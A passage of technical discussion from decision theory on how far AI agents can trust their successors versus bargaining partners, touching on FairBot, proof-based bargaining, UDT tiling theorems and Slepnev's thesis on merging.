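Successors and partners also differ in how far an agent can trust them. One commenter pointed out that an agent knows the goals it gives its successor, while a partner can fake its source code. Another doubted that an agent would know its successor's goals, since parents have at best a hazy idea of what their children will want. A third noted that an AI can build its successor in a test environment and inspect its code there, so the successor's code can't be faked. Merging reduces this difference if the parties build the joint AI together, because each then has to trust something more like a successor instead of the other's existing code.

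Merging still differs from self-modification in that a successor usually shares its maker's goals, because its maker chose them, whereas a partner usually has different goals. This difference doesn't affect FairBot, because mutual cooperation is the only pair of moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma that both players prefer to mutual defection. But suppose two programs have 100 units to divide, and each will agree only if it can prove that it will get a certain minimum. If their minimums are 80 and 50, they can't both find such a proof, so they fail to agree.

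A way to trust successors would therefore help two AIs check the joint agent they are building, but they would still need a way to choose the weights for their goals. The tiling theorems for UDT concern a single agent with one prior and one utility function, and they were proved without a theory of bargaining. Slepnev's thesis is more plausible in the other direction, because a theory of when agents with different goals should trust each other, and on what terms, would probably also cover successors, the easy case where there is nothing to bargain over.
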